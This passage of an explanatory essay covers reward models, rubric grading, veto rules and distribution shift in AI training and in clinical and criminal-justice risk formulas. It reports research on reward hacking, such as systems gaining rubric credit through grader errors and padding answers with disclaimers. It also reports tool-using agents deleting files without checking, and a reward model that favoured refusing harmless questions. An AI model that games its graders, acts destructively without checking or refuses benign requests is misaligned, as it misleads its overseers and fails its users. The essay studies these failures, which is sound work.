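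The study shows that when experts and a formula have the same facts, the experts' sense that a case is difficult is a poor reason to prefer their judgment. It can't show how experts handle broken-leg cases, because the experts never met the patients and could not notice anything beyond the 41 facts. A case may also be hard without being rare, because its cues point in different directions.

### Rare disasters in rewards

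Developers often judge a reward model by how many pairs of answers it ranks correctly. This is scoring by averages, and it can hide a rare but serious error. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pairs include an answer that would do great harm:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs ranked correctly, of 9,990 | 9,000 | 9,190 |
| Dangerous pairs ranked correctly, of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.1% | 91.9% |
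| Total harm, if an ordinary error counts 1 and a dangerous one 1,000 | 990 | 10,800 |

Model B looks better but does about eleven times as much harm. A smaller test might not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 such pairs has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

The training data have the same gap. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. If a project collects 200,000 and some dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 judgments, it can expect two examples and has a 14% chance of getting none. The reward model will still give a score in that situation, based on whatever it resembles in the data.

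Mistakes about unusual cases can also make a system too cautious. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that rewarded refusals to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" A second reward model, kept out of training, penalized the same refusals. Comparing the two exposed the error, but a developer with only the first would have seen its score go up.

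A reward can lead to a disaster even when it penalizes that disaster. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The requests were harmless, but occasionally a hidden fact made the direct approach destructive. The model could check first, but doing so slightly reduced its reward.

Suppose that deleting old files without checking earns 1 point, checking first earns 0.9, and deleting something vital earns −5. If 1% of unchecked deletions remove something vital, deleting without checking earns 0.94 on average, which is more than checking earns. This looks like the problem with the self-driving rewards, whose crash penalties were too low. With a penalty of 20, deleting without checking would average 0.79, less than checking.

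But GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group of attempts largely cancels the larger penalty. In a group of eight attempts, suppose five act directly and three check first. If there is no disaster, the direct attempts get +0.77 each after rescaling and the checks get −1.29. About 95% of such groups contain no disaster, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect them. If one direct attempt ends in disaster, it gets −2.64, the other direct attempts get +0.40 and the checks get +0.35. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 only changes the −2.64 to −2.65.

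Dong and colleagues made the penalties four and eight times as large, and most of the risky episodes still ended in harm. Their alternative, TAP, gives much more influence to the worst attempts in each group. In the example, GRPO pushes about twice as hard against the disaster as against a check in a group where nothing went wrong. With TAP, it is more than four times as hard. They tested the method on two sets of tasks and measured how often the system did harm when the hidden danger was present:

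| Model and tasks | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a self-adjusting harm penalty | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |

Ordinary training made both models more dangerous while improving their completion of safe tasks. TAP made them safer than they were at the start, but on SafeTask they still caused harm in most dangerous episodes. Both models are small, and larger ones may check more often even before this kind of training.

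*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) argues that preference training also averages away needs that differ from the typical user's. For users with those needs, the reward may be wrong every day, even if their cases are rare in the data.

### Hard rules and vetoes

Many developers handle critical errors with a rule that an answer's other strengths can't offset. In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing one item by meeting others, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests calculating how much of its score an answer keeps if it fails an essential requirement but meets everything else. With the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* and one item of each type, such an answer keeps 1.9/2.9, or 66%.

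A veto reduces the whole score to zero. In *GAPS* (2025), a test of medical answers, a single critical error is enough. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives no points for a machining program if the simulated tool hits something it shouldn't, however closely the finished part matches the design. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential item or only partly meets two. In *RUBAS* (2026), breaking a strict rule lowers the score for only one aspect of the system's behaviour, so good scores on other aspects can still make up some of the loss.

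A veto works like a weight larger than all the others combined, so the grader's mistakes on that item matter more than any others. If a grader fails 2% of faultless answers on each of five essential items, and these mistakes are independent, almost 10% of faultless answers get zero.

The problem is worse when the error is rare. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 contains a critical error, and the grader vetoes 95% of these but also vetoes 2% of the sound answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it correctly vetoes 95 and wrongly vetoes 1,998, so fewer than 1 veto in 20 is right. The veto is still worthwhile if letting one critical error through is worse than rejecting 21 sound answers, which is plausible for a fatal drug dose but not for a missing heading.

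Vetoes can also slow down training. If every attempt in a group breaks the rule, they all get zero, and GRPO has no differences to learn from. A weighted sum would still favour the attempts that came closest.

Hard rules have broken-leg cases of their own. A rule against deleting files without a backup would prevent a system from removing a virus that is spreading through them. Limits on a system's actions can also fail to prevent harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists violations in rare states as a known failure of control barrier functions, which are meant to keep a system within a safe range. It recommends stress-testing for these violations and reporting reward and harm separately, so that a high total can't hide unsafe episodes.

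A veto also covers only the dangers that someone thought to list. According to the grader instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), rubrics contain many items about what an answer should include but few about what it must avoid, because nobody can list all the ways an answer can go wrong. The grader therefore has to raise the weight of the few warnings there are, until ignoring one lowers the score by at least as much as adding more content could raise it. An answer still loses no points for a danger that none of the warnings describe.

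## Changed conditions between training and use

A formula that uses good cues and was fitted to many cases can still go wrong because conditions have changed since then.

### Two kinds of change

Suppose a café predicts its ice cream sales from the temperature. Its records cover days between 15 and 30 degrees, on which it sold 10 more ice creams for each degree above 15. A heatwave then brings days of 35 degrees. Temperature affects demand as it did before, but the café must now predict sales for days hotter than any in its records. Statisticians call this kind of change in the cases covariate shift.

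The following summer has ordinary weather, but a supermarket next door starts selling cheaper ice cream. A day at 25 degrees now brings fewer sales than it used to, so the relationship between the cue (temperature) and sales has changed.

A change in the mix of cases does no harm if the formula is correct over the whole range of inputs, but a straight-line formula may be correct over only part of it. The formula predicts that the café will sell 200 ice creams at 35 degrees, but if the freezer holds only 150, that prediction is 50 too high.

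A change in meaning can shift every prediction by the same amount, make the weights wrong, or both. If the supermarket takes 40 sales a day from the café whatever the weather, every prediction is 40 too high, but the café still knows which days will be busiest. If it takes more sales on hot days, the weight on temperature is wrong too. A uniform shift matters when a doctor tells a family the odds, but not when a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, because both the Bradley-Terry formula and GRPO use only the differences between scores.

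### When a linear model does better in a new setting

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, ask when a weighted sum will survive a change in meaning better than a flexible model, which can also learn curves, thresholds and combinations of cues. They split the best possible prediction from the cues x into two parts:

m(x) = ℓ(x) + g(x)

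The linear part, ℓ, is the same in the old setting and the new one. The nonlinear part, g, is whatever ℓ leaves out, and it may differ between the settings. An ideal linear model predicts ℓ, and an ideal flexible model predicts ℓ + g_old. In the new setting, the linear model therefore misses g_new, while the flexible model misses g_new − g_old. The difference between their average squared errors is

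flexible error − linear error = average of g_old² − 2 × average of (g_old × g_new)

Dividing the second average by the first gives the overlap, A, which measures how strongly the old pattern persists in the new setting. If the old part's size (the average of g_old²) is 1, the flexible model is worse than the linear model by 1 − 2A, so the linear model is better when A is below one half. For example, the flexible model is worse by 0.4 when A is 0.3 and better by 0.6 when A is 0.8.

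For example, suppose a hospital records whether patients are over 70 and whether they have diabetes, and the four possible groups are equally common. The true risk is 10 points higher than the best weighted sum predicts for patients with both cues or neither, and 10 points lower for patients with only one. At a second hospital, the pattern is the same but its size is only 3 points. The linear model, which leaves the pattern out, is off by 3 points for everyone, and the flexible model, which learned the old size, is off by 7. Their squared errors are 9 and 49, and the difference of 40 is 0.4 times the old pattern's squared size, 100. If the pattern at the second hospital were 8 points, the errors would be 8 and 2, and the flexible model's squared error would be lower by 64 − 4 = 60. At 5 points, the two models' errors would be equal.

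In practice, both models also make errors because they learn from limited data, as fitted weights do in small samples. If the loss from these errors is 0.4 greater for the flexible model than for the linear one, the threshold for the overlap rises from 0.5 to 0.7. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the patterns.

### Why complicated patterns are fragile

A nonlinear pattern may fail in a new setting because it was a proxy for an unrecorded factor. Suppose frailty raises the risk of death, and frail patients at one hospital tend to be thin and miss appointments. A flexible model can learn to treat this combination as a sign of frailty. At a hospital with poor bus service, many healthy people also miss appointments, so the combination is a much weaker sign of frailty. An unrecorded factor causes this problem only if its relationship to the recorded cues differs between the settings.

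Noisy measurement also makes complicated patterns harder to learn. Suppose a test result has a correlation of r with a patient's true health, and both are normally distributed. Lin and colleagues split the relation between true health and the outcome into a straight-line part (degree 1), a part with one bend (degree 2), a part with two bends (degree 3) and so on. When a model has only the test result, the part of degree k is multiplied by r^k. If r is 0.7, the straight-line part keeps 70% of its size, the one-bend part 49% and the two-bend part 34%.

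When a test is noisy, patients with the same result differ in their true health, and the model can predict only their average outcome. Averaging flattens nearby peaks and dips in the relation between health and outcome, but a slope remains. Noise doesn't make a curved relation straight. If risk is high at both extremes of health and low in the middle, a noisy test makes the curve shallower, but a straight line still can't describe it.

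Lin and colleagues note several limits to their argument. Some nonlinear patterns are stable, and leaving them out makes predictions worse. With enough data from several settings, a flexible model may learn which patterns to keep. The result concerns average squared error, so it doesn't cover rare but severe failures. Above all, the proof assumes the linear part stays the same. But a cue with a linear relation to the outcome can also stop predicting it, and a linear model learns such a shortcut as easily as a flexible one.

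### How formulas go out of date

In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) fitted formulas to data on people from Chicago born between 1979 and 1988, then used them to predict arrests in early adulthood among people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as crime was falling. A formula with six cues, including sex, self-control and family poverty, overestimated the younger group's risk by about 89%. When it predicted a 60% chance of arrest, the actual rate was about 32%. A formula with 35 cues overestimated the risk by 56%, and more flexible models had similar problems.

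The order of the predictions stayed more accurate. The chance of ranking someone with an arrest above someone without one fell from 73% to 67% for the six-cue formula and from 73% to 71% for the longer one. But new formulas fitted to the younger group agreed with the old ones on an average of only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter. The study had only 1,057 participants, so some of this disagreement may be due to chance. The links between the cues and arrest had also changed, so lowering every prediction by the same amount would not fully correct the formulas. Sampson (2026), one of the study's researchers, argues that a correct ranking is not enough because the actual probability of harm is what matters in the end.

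The weights were more stable in Polish intensive care. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) divided 25,344 admissions between 2010 and 2020 into five periods. Of the 48 cues, 22 changed their relation to death. For example, high blood pressure was associated with a lower risk of death in the first period but not in later ones. Doctors recorded it in 37.5% of patients at first and 61.1% by the end, so it probably no longer identified the same kind of patient.

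Yet a formula fitted to the first four periods ranked patients in the fifth as well as it had ranked earlier ones, and its weights still applied. Its only error was in the overall death rate, which it predicted would be 44.4% but was 40.5%. The flat maximum may help explain why the formula still ranked patients well, since moderate changes to some weights barely affect a sum. Many of the 22 changes also reflected differences in which hospitals and patients were in the data, and only six remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

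Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, compared simple and flexible models directly. They fitted models to British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on later ones, using a score that combines five measures of accuracy. All the models got worse between the first three months of 2017 and the same months of 2019:

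| Model | Loss | Score in early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.029 | 0.716 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.024 | 0.713 |
| Logistic regression | 0.021 | 0.710 |
| Neural network | 0.027 | 0.705 |
| EuroSCORE II (an established formula) | 0.014 | 0.457 |

Logistic regression lost less performance than the three flexible models. It overtook the neural network, but XGBoost and the random forest stayed ahead, so the extra patterns they had learned apparently still helped. EuroSCORE II lost the least but performed by far the worst throughout, so a small loss does not show that a formula is good. Logistic regression's risk estimates stayed accurate, but its ability to rank patients declined faster than XGBoost's, so its advantage was limited to some measures.

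Results from other medical studies are also mixed. In *Development of Electronic Health Record–Based Prediction Models for 30-Day Readmission Risk*, two of three linear models ranked heart attack patients poorly by readmission risk at a new hospital. The rankings from random forests and boosted trees worsened less, but their risk estimates were badly off. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites one study in which logistic regression estimated risk more accurately than tree models in later years, and another in which logistic regression's estimates were far off.

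### Whether experts adapt better

Bradford Hill argued, in a passage that Recht quotes, that experts also rely on past cases. A change that makes a formula's predictions wrong can therefore mislead a doctor too. The doctor has seen fewer cases and may not learn how they turned out.

Experts can know about a change before it appears in any record of outcomes. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, an earlier version of EuroSCORE quickly went out of date because patients' outcomes were improving. A surgeon who had switched to a safer technique would have known that the old death rates were too high, though not by how much.

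None of these studies followed experts and a formula through the same change. The closest comparison is the Edinburgh stroke study, in which formulas from other countries ranked patients about as well as local doctors did, but most of the formulas underestimated the risk. This suggests that experts have no great advantage in ranking cases in a new setting, and that the overall level of a formula's predictions needs the most correction.

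Correcting the level of the predictions takes relatively few new outcomes. In the Polish data, about 630 patients would be enough to put the observed death rate two standard errors below the predicted one, and the hospitals admitted that many in about five months. Finding new weights for dozens of cues would take far more. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* recommends revising formulas regularly. The developers of QRISK, a British formula for heart disease and stroke, do this every year. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using a formula can itself change how the cues relate to the outcome, so updates may be necessary even if nothing else changes.

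### Reward models outside their training data

A reward model may face unfamiliar subjects, answers from a different language model, or users whose preferences have changed. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well two kinds cope with new subjects and new wording. The first is the ordinary kind, with a linear layer on top of a language model. The second, an implicit reward model, has no such layer. Its score for an answer is based on how much more probable training has made that answer. The researchers built both from the same six small language models and the same comparisons, and measured how often each preferred the better answer:

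| Trained on | Tested on | Linear layer | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Reward models with a linear layer did better with new wording than implicit reward models, because the linear layer uses a representation of the whole answer that largely captures its meaning, while the implicit score depends more on the exact words. But the implicit models did better when trained on chat and tested on maths and code. Both kinds were close to chance when trained on maths and tested on chat and code.

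This does not directly test Lin and colleagues' argument, because they define "linear" relative to a fixed list of cues, while both kinds of reward model learn their cues in training. Even the model with a linear layer can therefore pick up complicated patterns. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots, warns that learned rewards of any form can give unreliable scores in unfamiliar situations.

Accuracy does not always fall so much. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which translating the questions reduced a reward model's accuracy only from 72.3% to 70.3%. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones reduced it to 65.7%, but this can also make a good answer worse.

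When preferences change, the learned reward goes out of date even if the questions and answers stay the same. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives older comparisons exponentially less weight. If the weight halves every six months, a comparison from two years ago counts one-sixteenth as much as a new one. But the reward model then learns from less data, so its own weights are less certain.

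### Length and formatting as shortcuts

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found a simple shortcut in a widely used benchmark. In its maths questions, the right solution always gave the final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gave it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

A fixed bonus for the box would explain this. Suppose a reward model scores the right solution 1 point higher for its reasoning and adds 1.5 points to whichever solution has the box. The right solution then leads by 2.5 points in the original format and trails by 0.5 after the swap. This bonus is linear, so a simpler formula would not have prevented it.

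Length is a harder case, because longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose people in the training data wrote more only when they had more to say, so that each extra 100 words went with 1 more point of quality. In answers from a wordier language model, 100 extra words might add only 0.3 points. Keeping the full bonus would then overstate the value of those words by 0.7 points, while ignoring length would understate it by 0.3. If length is unrelated to the other cues and varies as much as before, a reward model that ignored it would predict quality better than one that kept the full bonus. A language model trained on the reward can also cause this change by padding its answers.

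One remedy is to train a reward model to give an answer and a paraphrase of it similar scores. Wu and colleagues compared such a model with an ordinary one on original questions and answers, and on versions rewritten in many ways that should not affect which answer is better:

| Questions | Ordinary, original | Ordinary, rewritten | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
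| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the loss in every category, but it also lowered accuracy on the original questions. In the safety category, the ordinary model still performed better after the rewriting.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to remove shortcuts without listing them first. They had a language model rewrite answers so that one real quality, such as factual accuracy, became better or worse. They also attached pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labelled each pair a tie, because neither answer addresses the new question. This teaches the reward model not to reward length or style alone. The method raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark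 by up to 5.4%, but it still relies on the language model to identify which qualities are real.

### Rubrics and black-box reward models

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics should be less brittle than ordinary reward models because they contain the reasons for preferring an answer, not just a ranking. This is plausible for an item such as "gives the correct dose", which means the same thing whoever wrote the answer. But the grader that applies the item is also a learned model, and it may score an unfamiliar answer incorrectly.

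Rubrics may also need less data. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), adding 5,000 answers from other language models to the training data did not help an ordinary reward model guide the system being trained. Other researchers have succeeded with this approach, but they used up to 20 million examples. Specialized fields such as healthcare rarely have that much data. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), rubrics learned from general chat also helped on other subjects, but less than half as much. They raised graders' accuracy by 6.6% on chat, and by 2.0% to 2.6% on maths, code and safety.

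Direct comparisons of rubrics and ordinary reward models disagree. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models often become much less accurate on hard comparisons, while its rubric method is steadier. But Sun and colleagues found that their learned rubrics stayed within 1.1 points of Skywork, an ordinary reward model, at all three levels of difficulty on one benchmark. Across three general benchmarks, Skywork averaged 90.3%, about three points more than the rubrics. The gap was widest on safety questions, where Skywork scored 95.7% to the rubrics' 82.8% on one benchmark and 96.7% to 72.4% on another. Skywork's training data included comparisons made specifically for safety, so its lead on these questions is partly due to training on the right subject.

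A model with a high average score can still be brittle. Wu and colleagues changed a few words without changing the meaning, and a Skywork model reversed its preference. To find out whether rubrics are more robust, researchers would have to test both kinds of reward on the same rewrites.

A grader can stay accurate as the system it scores changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers calibrated these estimates without using answers from the system they would train. During training, they compared the rewards for 25,600 of the system's answers with an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the system's true accuracy throughout, so training never led the system to answers that the grader overrated on average. However, the system was small, with 1.7 billion parameters,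 and training lasted only 100 steps.

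## What happens when a system optimizes the score

Burgess devised his parole score after the men had left prison, so none of them could have shaped their records to suit it. In AI training, the score comes first, and the system learns to do whatever raises it. An initially accurate reward can therefore become inaccurate even if the users and their questions stay the same.

### When people learn the formula

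People also adapt to a formula when they know how it works and can gain from doing so. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in 2003 that teachers or administrators cheated on standardized tests in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year, and that even small changes in incentives affected how often they cheated. In Colombia, households qualified for welfare programmes if their poverty score was below a cut-off. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials learned the formula, suspiciously many scores fell just below the cut-off. In the United States, some people with poor credit have paid to join a stranger's old, well-managed credit card account, which can raise their own credit score.

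Some responses to a formula are harmless or even useful. Someone who starts paying bills on time to get a better credit score becomes a safer borrower, but renting a stranger's payment history raises the same score without changing how the person handles money. In old records, a good payment history predicts repayment because few people had a reason to fake one. Those records don't show which cues will still predict repayment once people try to raise them.

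Many people don't try to cheat because it takes effort and they might get caught. Neither deters an AI system in training unless the reward accounts for it, and the system can make thousands of attempts.

### Choosing among the best options

The flat maximum weakens when the cues are negatively correlated. The two committees each give double weight to a different cue, so the correlation between their scores is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between the cues. It is .50 when r is −.5, zero when r is −.8, and about −.36 when r is −.9, which means the committees then rank the options in partly opposite orders.

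Cues tend to become negatively correlated once the bad options are gone. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, show this with eight imaginary cars, each with random scores on four qualities. None of the qualities are negatively correlated across all eight cars. But four of the cars are worse than some other car on every quality, so no sensible buyer would consider them. Among the four that remain, the second quality has a correlation of −.89 with the third and −.62 with the fourth. Suppose the buyer's true weights are .4, .4, .1 and .1:

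| Car | Scores on the four qualities | Total with true weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37, 77, 99, 96 | 65.1 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 89, 85, 28, 63 | 78.7 | 66.3 |
| 7 | 2, 81, 29, 0 | 36.1 | 28.0 |
| 8 | 5, 91, 0, 0 | 38.4 | 24.0 |

Equal weights pick car 2, which is worth 17% less to this buyer than car 3.

Stillwell and Edwards credit the idea to David Seaver, who tested it as a graduate student in 1973 with 1,000 simulated options. Scores from equal weights correlated .75 with scores from the true weights across all the options, but only .51 across the 100 that no other option clearly beat. When the weights were the wrong size but kept the true order, the correlation was .96 even among those 100.

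McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argued that correlations are the wrong test because a decision maker needs the best option, not an accurate ranking of every option. Suppose the options lie on a quarter circle, so that the squares of their scores on two qualities add up to 1, and the true weights are .75 and .25. Equal-weight scores then explain only about 12% of the variation in the options' true value. But the option with the highest equal-weight score, which has .71 on both qualities, is still worth 90% as much as the best one. Reversing the weights would lead to an option worth 40% less than the best. So a weaker form of the flat maximum still holds in this case, as long as the weights are in roughly the right order.

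The losses are larger when the tradeoff is closer to a straight line. Suppose an AI system has 300 words to divide between facts and reassurance, and each word earns a fixed number of points for its type. The highest-scoring answer uses only the type that earns more per word, even if the difference is slight, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the answer from all facts to all reassurance. McClelland calculates that equal weights can lose up to 47% of the value when tradeoffs are nearly straight.

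McClelland also reanalyzed the Denver police bullets, which Dawes had cited as a success for equal weights. Of the 80 bullets the experts had rated, only three could come first in a weighted sum of stopping power and low risk of injury. If stopping power deserved a weight of .7, the bullet that equal weights picked would be worth 35% less than the best one. In another example, from Newman (1976), equal weights picked a car that scored 59 points on a motoring club's scale, while the club's weights would have picked one that scored 68. Ranking the 11 qualities by importance and using the ranks as weights led to the same car as the club's weights.

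Dawes defended correlations by arguing that most social decisions involve choosing the best from a set, and that correlations reflect rankings well. His argument is reasonable for a committee with many applicants, since much of its work is rejecting weak ones, but less reasonable for AI training, which keeps moving toward the top of the ranking, where the tradeoffs are.

### Goals the reward leaves out

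So far, the formula has included every quality that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when some are missing. In its model, people care about several qualities of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited. The reward includes only some of these qualities, and the system raises the reward as far as it can.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of all four. Limited attention means that the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Since diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the reward includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with 1 for each of the two rewarded qualities and 7 for each of the other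 two, and always uses all the available attention:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the reward helps at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls. The last step raises the reward by only 0.1 but lowers the true value by 1.9.

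The damage is limited here because no quality can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value can fall below any level, whatever the weights on the included qualities, if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted quality can get bad enough. The second is that any change to the world becomes impossible or undesirable when taken far enough. This second condition holds, for example, when each quality brings less added benefit, or takes more resources to raise, as it increases.

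The NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) questioned how well the result applies to real systems. The model assumes endless optimization, but most developers stop early. A developer who stopped in the third row of the table would have done very well. However, the theorem doesn't show how to find that row, and the developer couldn't identify it from the reward, which rises throughout.

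### Small average errors and large losses

A learned reward might include everything that matters and still fail because of a few errors. Suppose the possible answers to a question fall into 10,000 kinds, all equally common in the test data. The reward model scores 9,999 of them correctly, and the best of these gets 5 points. The last kind is worthless and should get 0, but the model gives it 10. The average error is only 0.001 points, yet a system that maximizes the score will always give the worthless answer.

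A small enough error would prevent this. If the average error were below 0.0005, the errors would total less than 5 points, too little to lift a worthless answer above the best one. But with ten million kinds of answers, the average error would have to be a thousand times smaller. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved general versions of both points in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A sufficiently low error guarantees good behaviour, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of training data for which the trained system can behave badly.

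A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is a weaker guide to how well the model will work in training than it seems, because training favors the highest-scoring answers, which may be rare in the benchmark.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small but especially harmful error, which is rewarding a useful step toward a goal as if it were part of the goal. Suppose a system earns 100 points for reaching the goal but then needs about 1,000 steps to reach it again, an average of about 0.1 points per step. If it also earns 5 points for every step spent at a halfway stage, it will score highest by staying there forever. The participant in Booth's experiment whose agent kept drinking and never ate made much the same mistake.

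### How far to push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a language model to score well on one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check the results.

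They measured optimization by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the trained system gives every answer with the same probability as the starting model and grows as the probabilities move apart. Generating 100 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one gives a KL divergence of about 3.6. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

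R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for instance, the gold score rises to a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7. It is back down to 0.98 at d = 5 and to zero, no better than before training, at d = 7.4. The smaller reward model's own score gives no warning of the decline. Larger language models gained less from optimization but passed their peak at about the same divergence.

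Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. They treat the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, people have looked at no more than 2M answers, so the system can do no better than find the best of those that fit the question. If p is the share of answers that fit a given question and K is the KL divergence, the gain over the starting model is at most

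σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

If every answer fits (p = 1), the gain from 1,000 comparisons can't exceed 3.9 standard deviations, and divergence beyond 7.6 is wasted or harmful. With a million comparisons, the gain limit is 5.4 standard deviations and the divergence limit is 14.5, so a thousand times as much data raises the possible gain by less than 40%.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. As in the 2022 experiments, the gold model is itself a learned reward function, so the experiments can't reveal mistakes that it shares with the smaller models, or mistakes that people would notice but the gold score doesn't reflect.

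### Training against rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues looked for the same problem with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then checked the same answers against the same rubric items.

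Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of newly passed items that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Most of the system's score gains late in training with the weak grader were therefore undeserved.

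Ordinary grading mistakes were enough for the system to gain undeserved credit. In 36% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, an item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

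A better grader did not solve the whole problem. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the system trained with the strong grader to the original model on 86% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78%. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
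| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics help explain these results. Items that reward an answer for containing something made up 90% of the total weight, and answers met 43% of them, up from 28%. Items that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something made up only 9%, and answers met 50% of them, down slightly from 52%. Answers got longer and made more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an item that asks for a recommendation to see a healthcare provider, which a system can meet by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

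Changing the weights within that 90% would not help much, because every item in it rewards adding something. This is a milder form of the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The system gave up some brevity and accuracy, which the rubric barely covers, to gain more of what the rubric does cover.

The judges without the rubric may have their own faults, such as being too hard on long answers, and no doctors compared the medical answers. The researchers trained each version only once and did not test whether changing the rubrics would have prevented the decline. Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, kept rising with the strong grader, but this test is a weaker check than it seems because it also uses a rubric, with 76% of its weight on what answers should contain.

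Reweighting a rubric can work well when the optimization is gentle. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) derived 329 rubric items from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They scored answers with a weighted sum of 89 of these items, picked the highest-scoring answer to each question from a fixed pool, and trained three models to imitate those answers. Changing the weights on political arguments moved the models' answers to the left or right as intended, even on topics excluded from training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful, but also more harmful.

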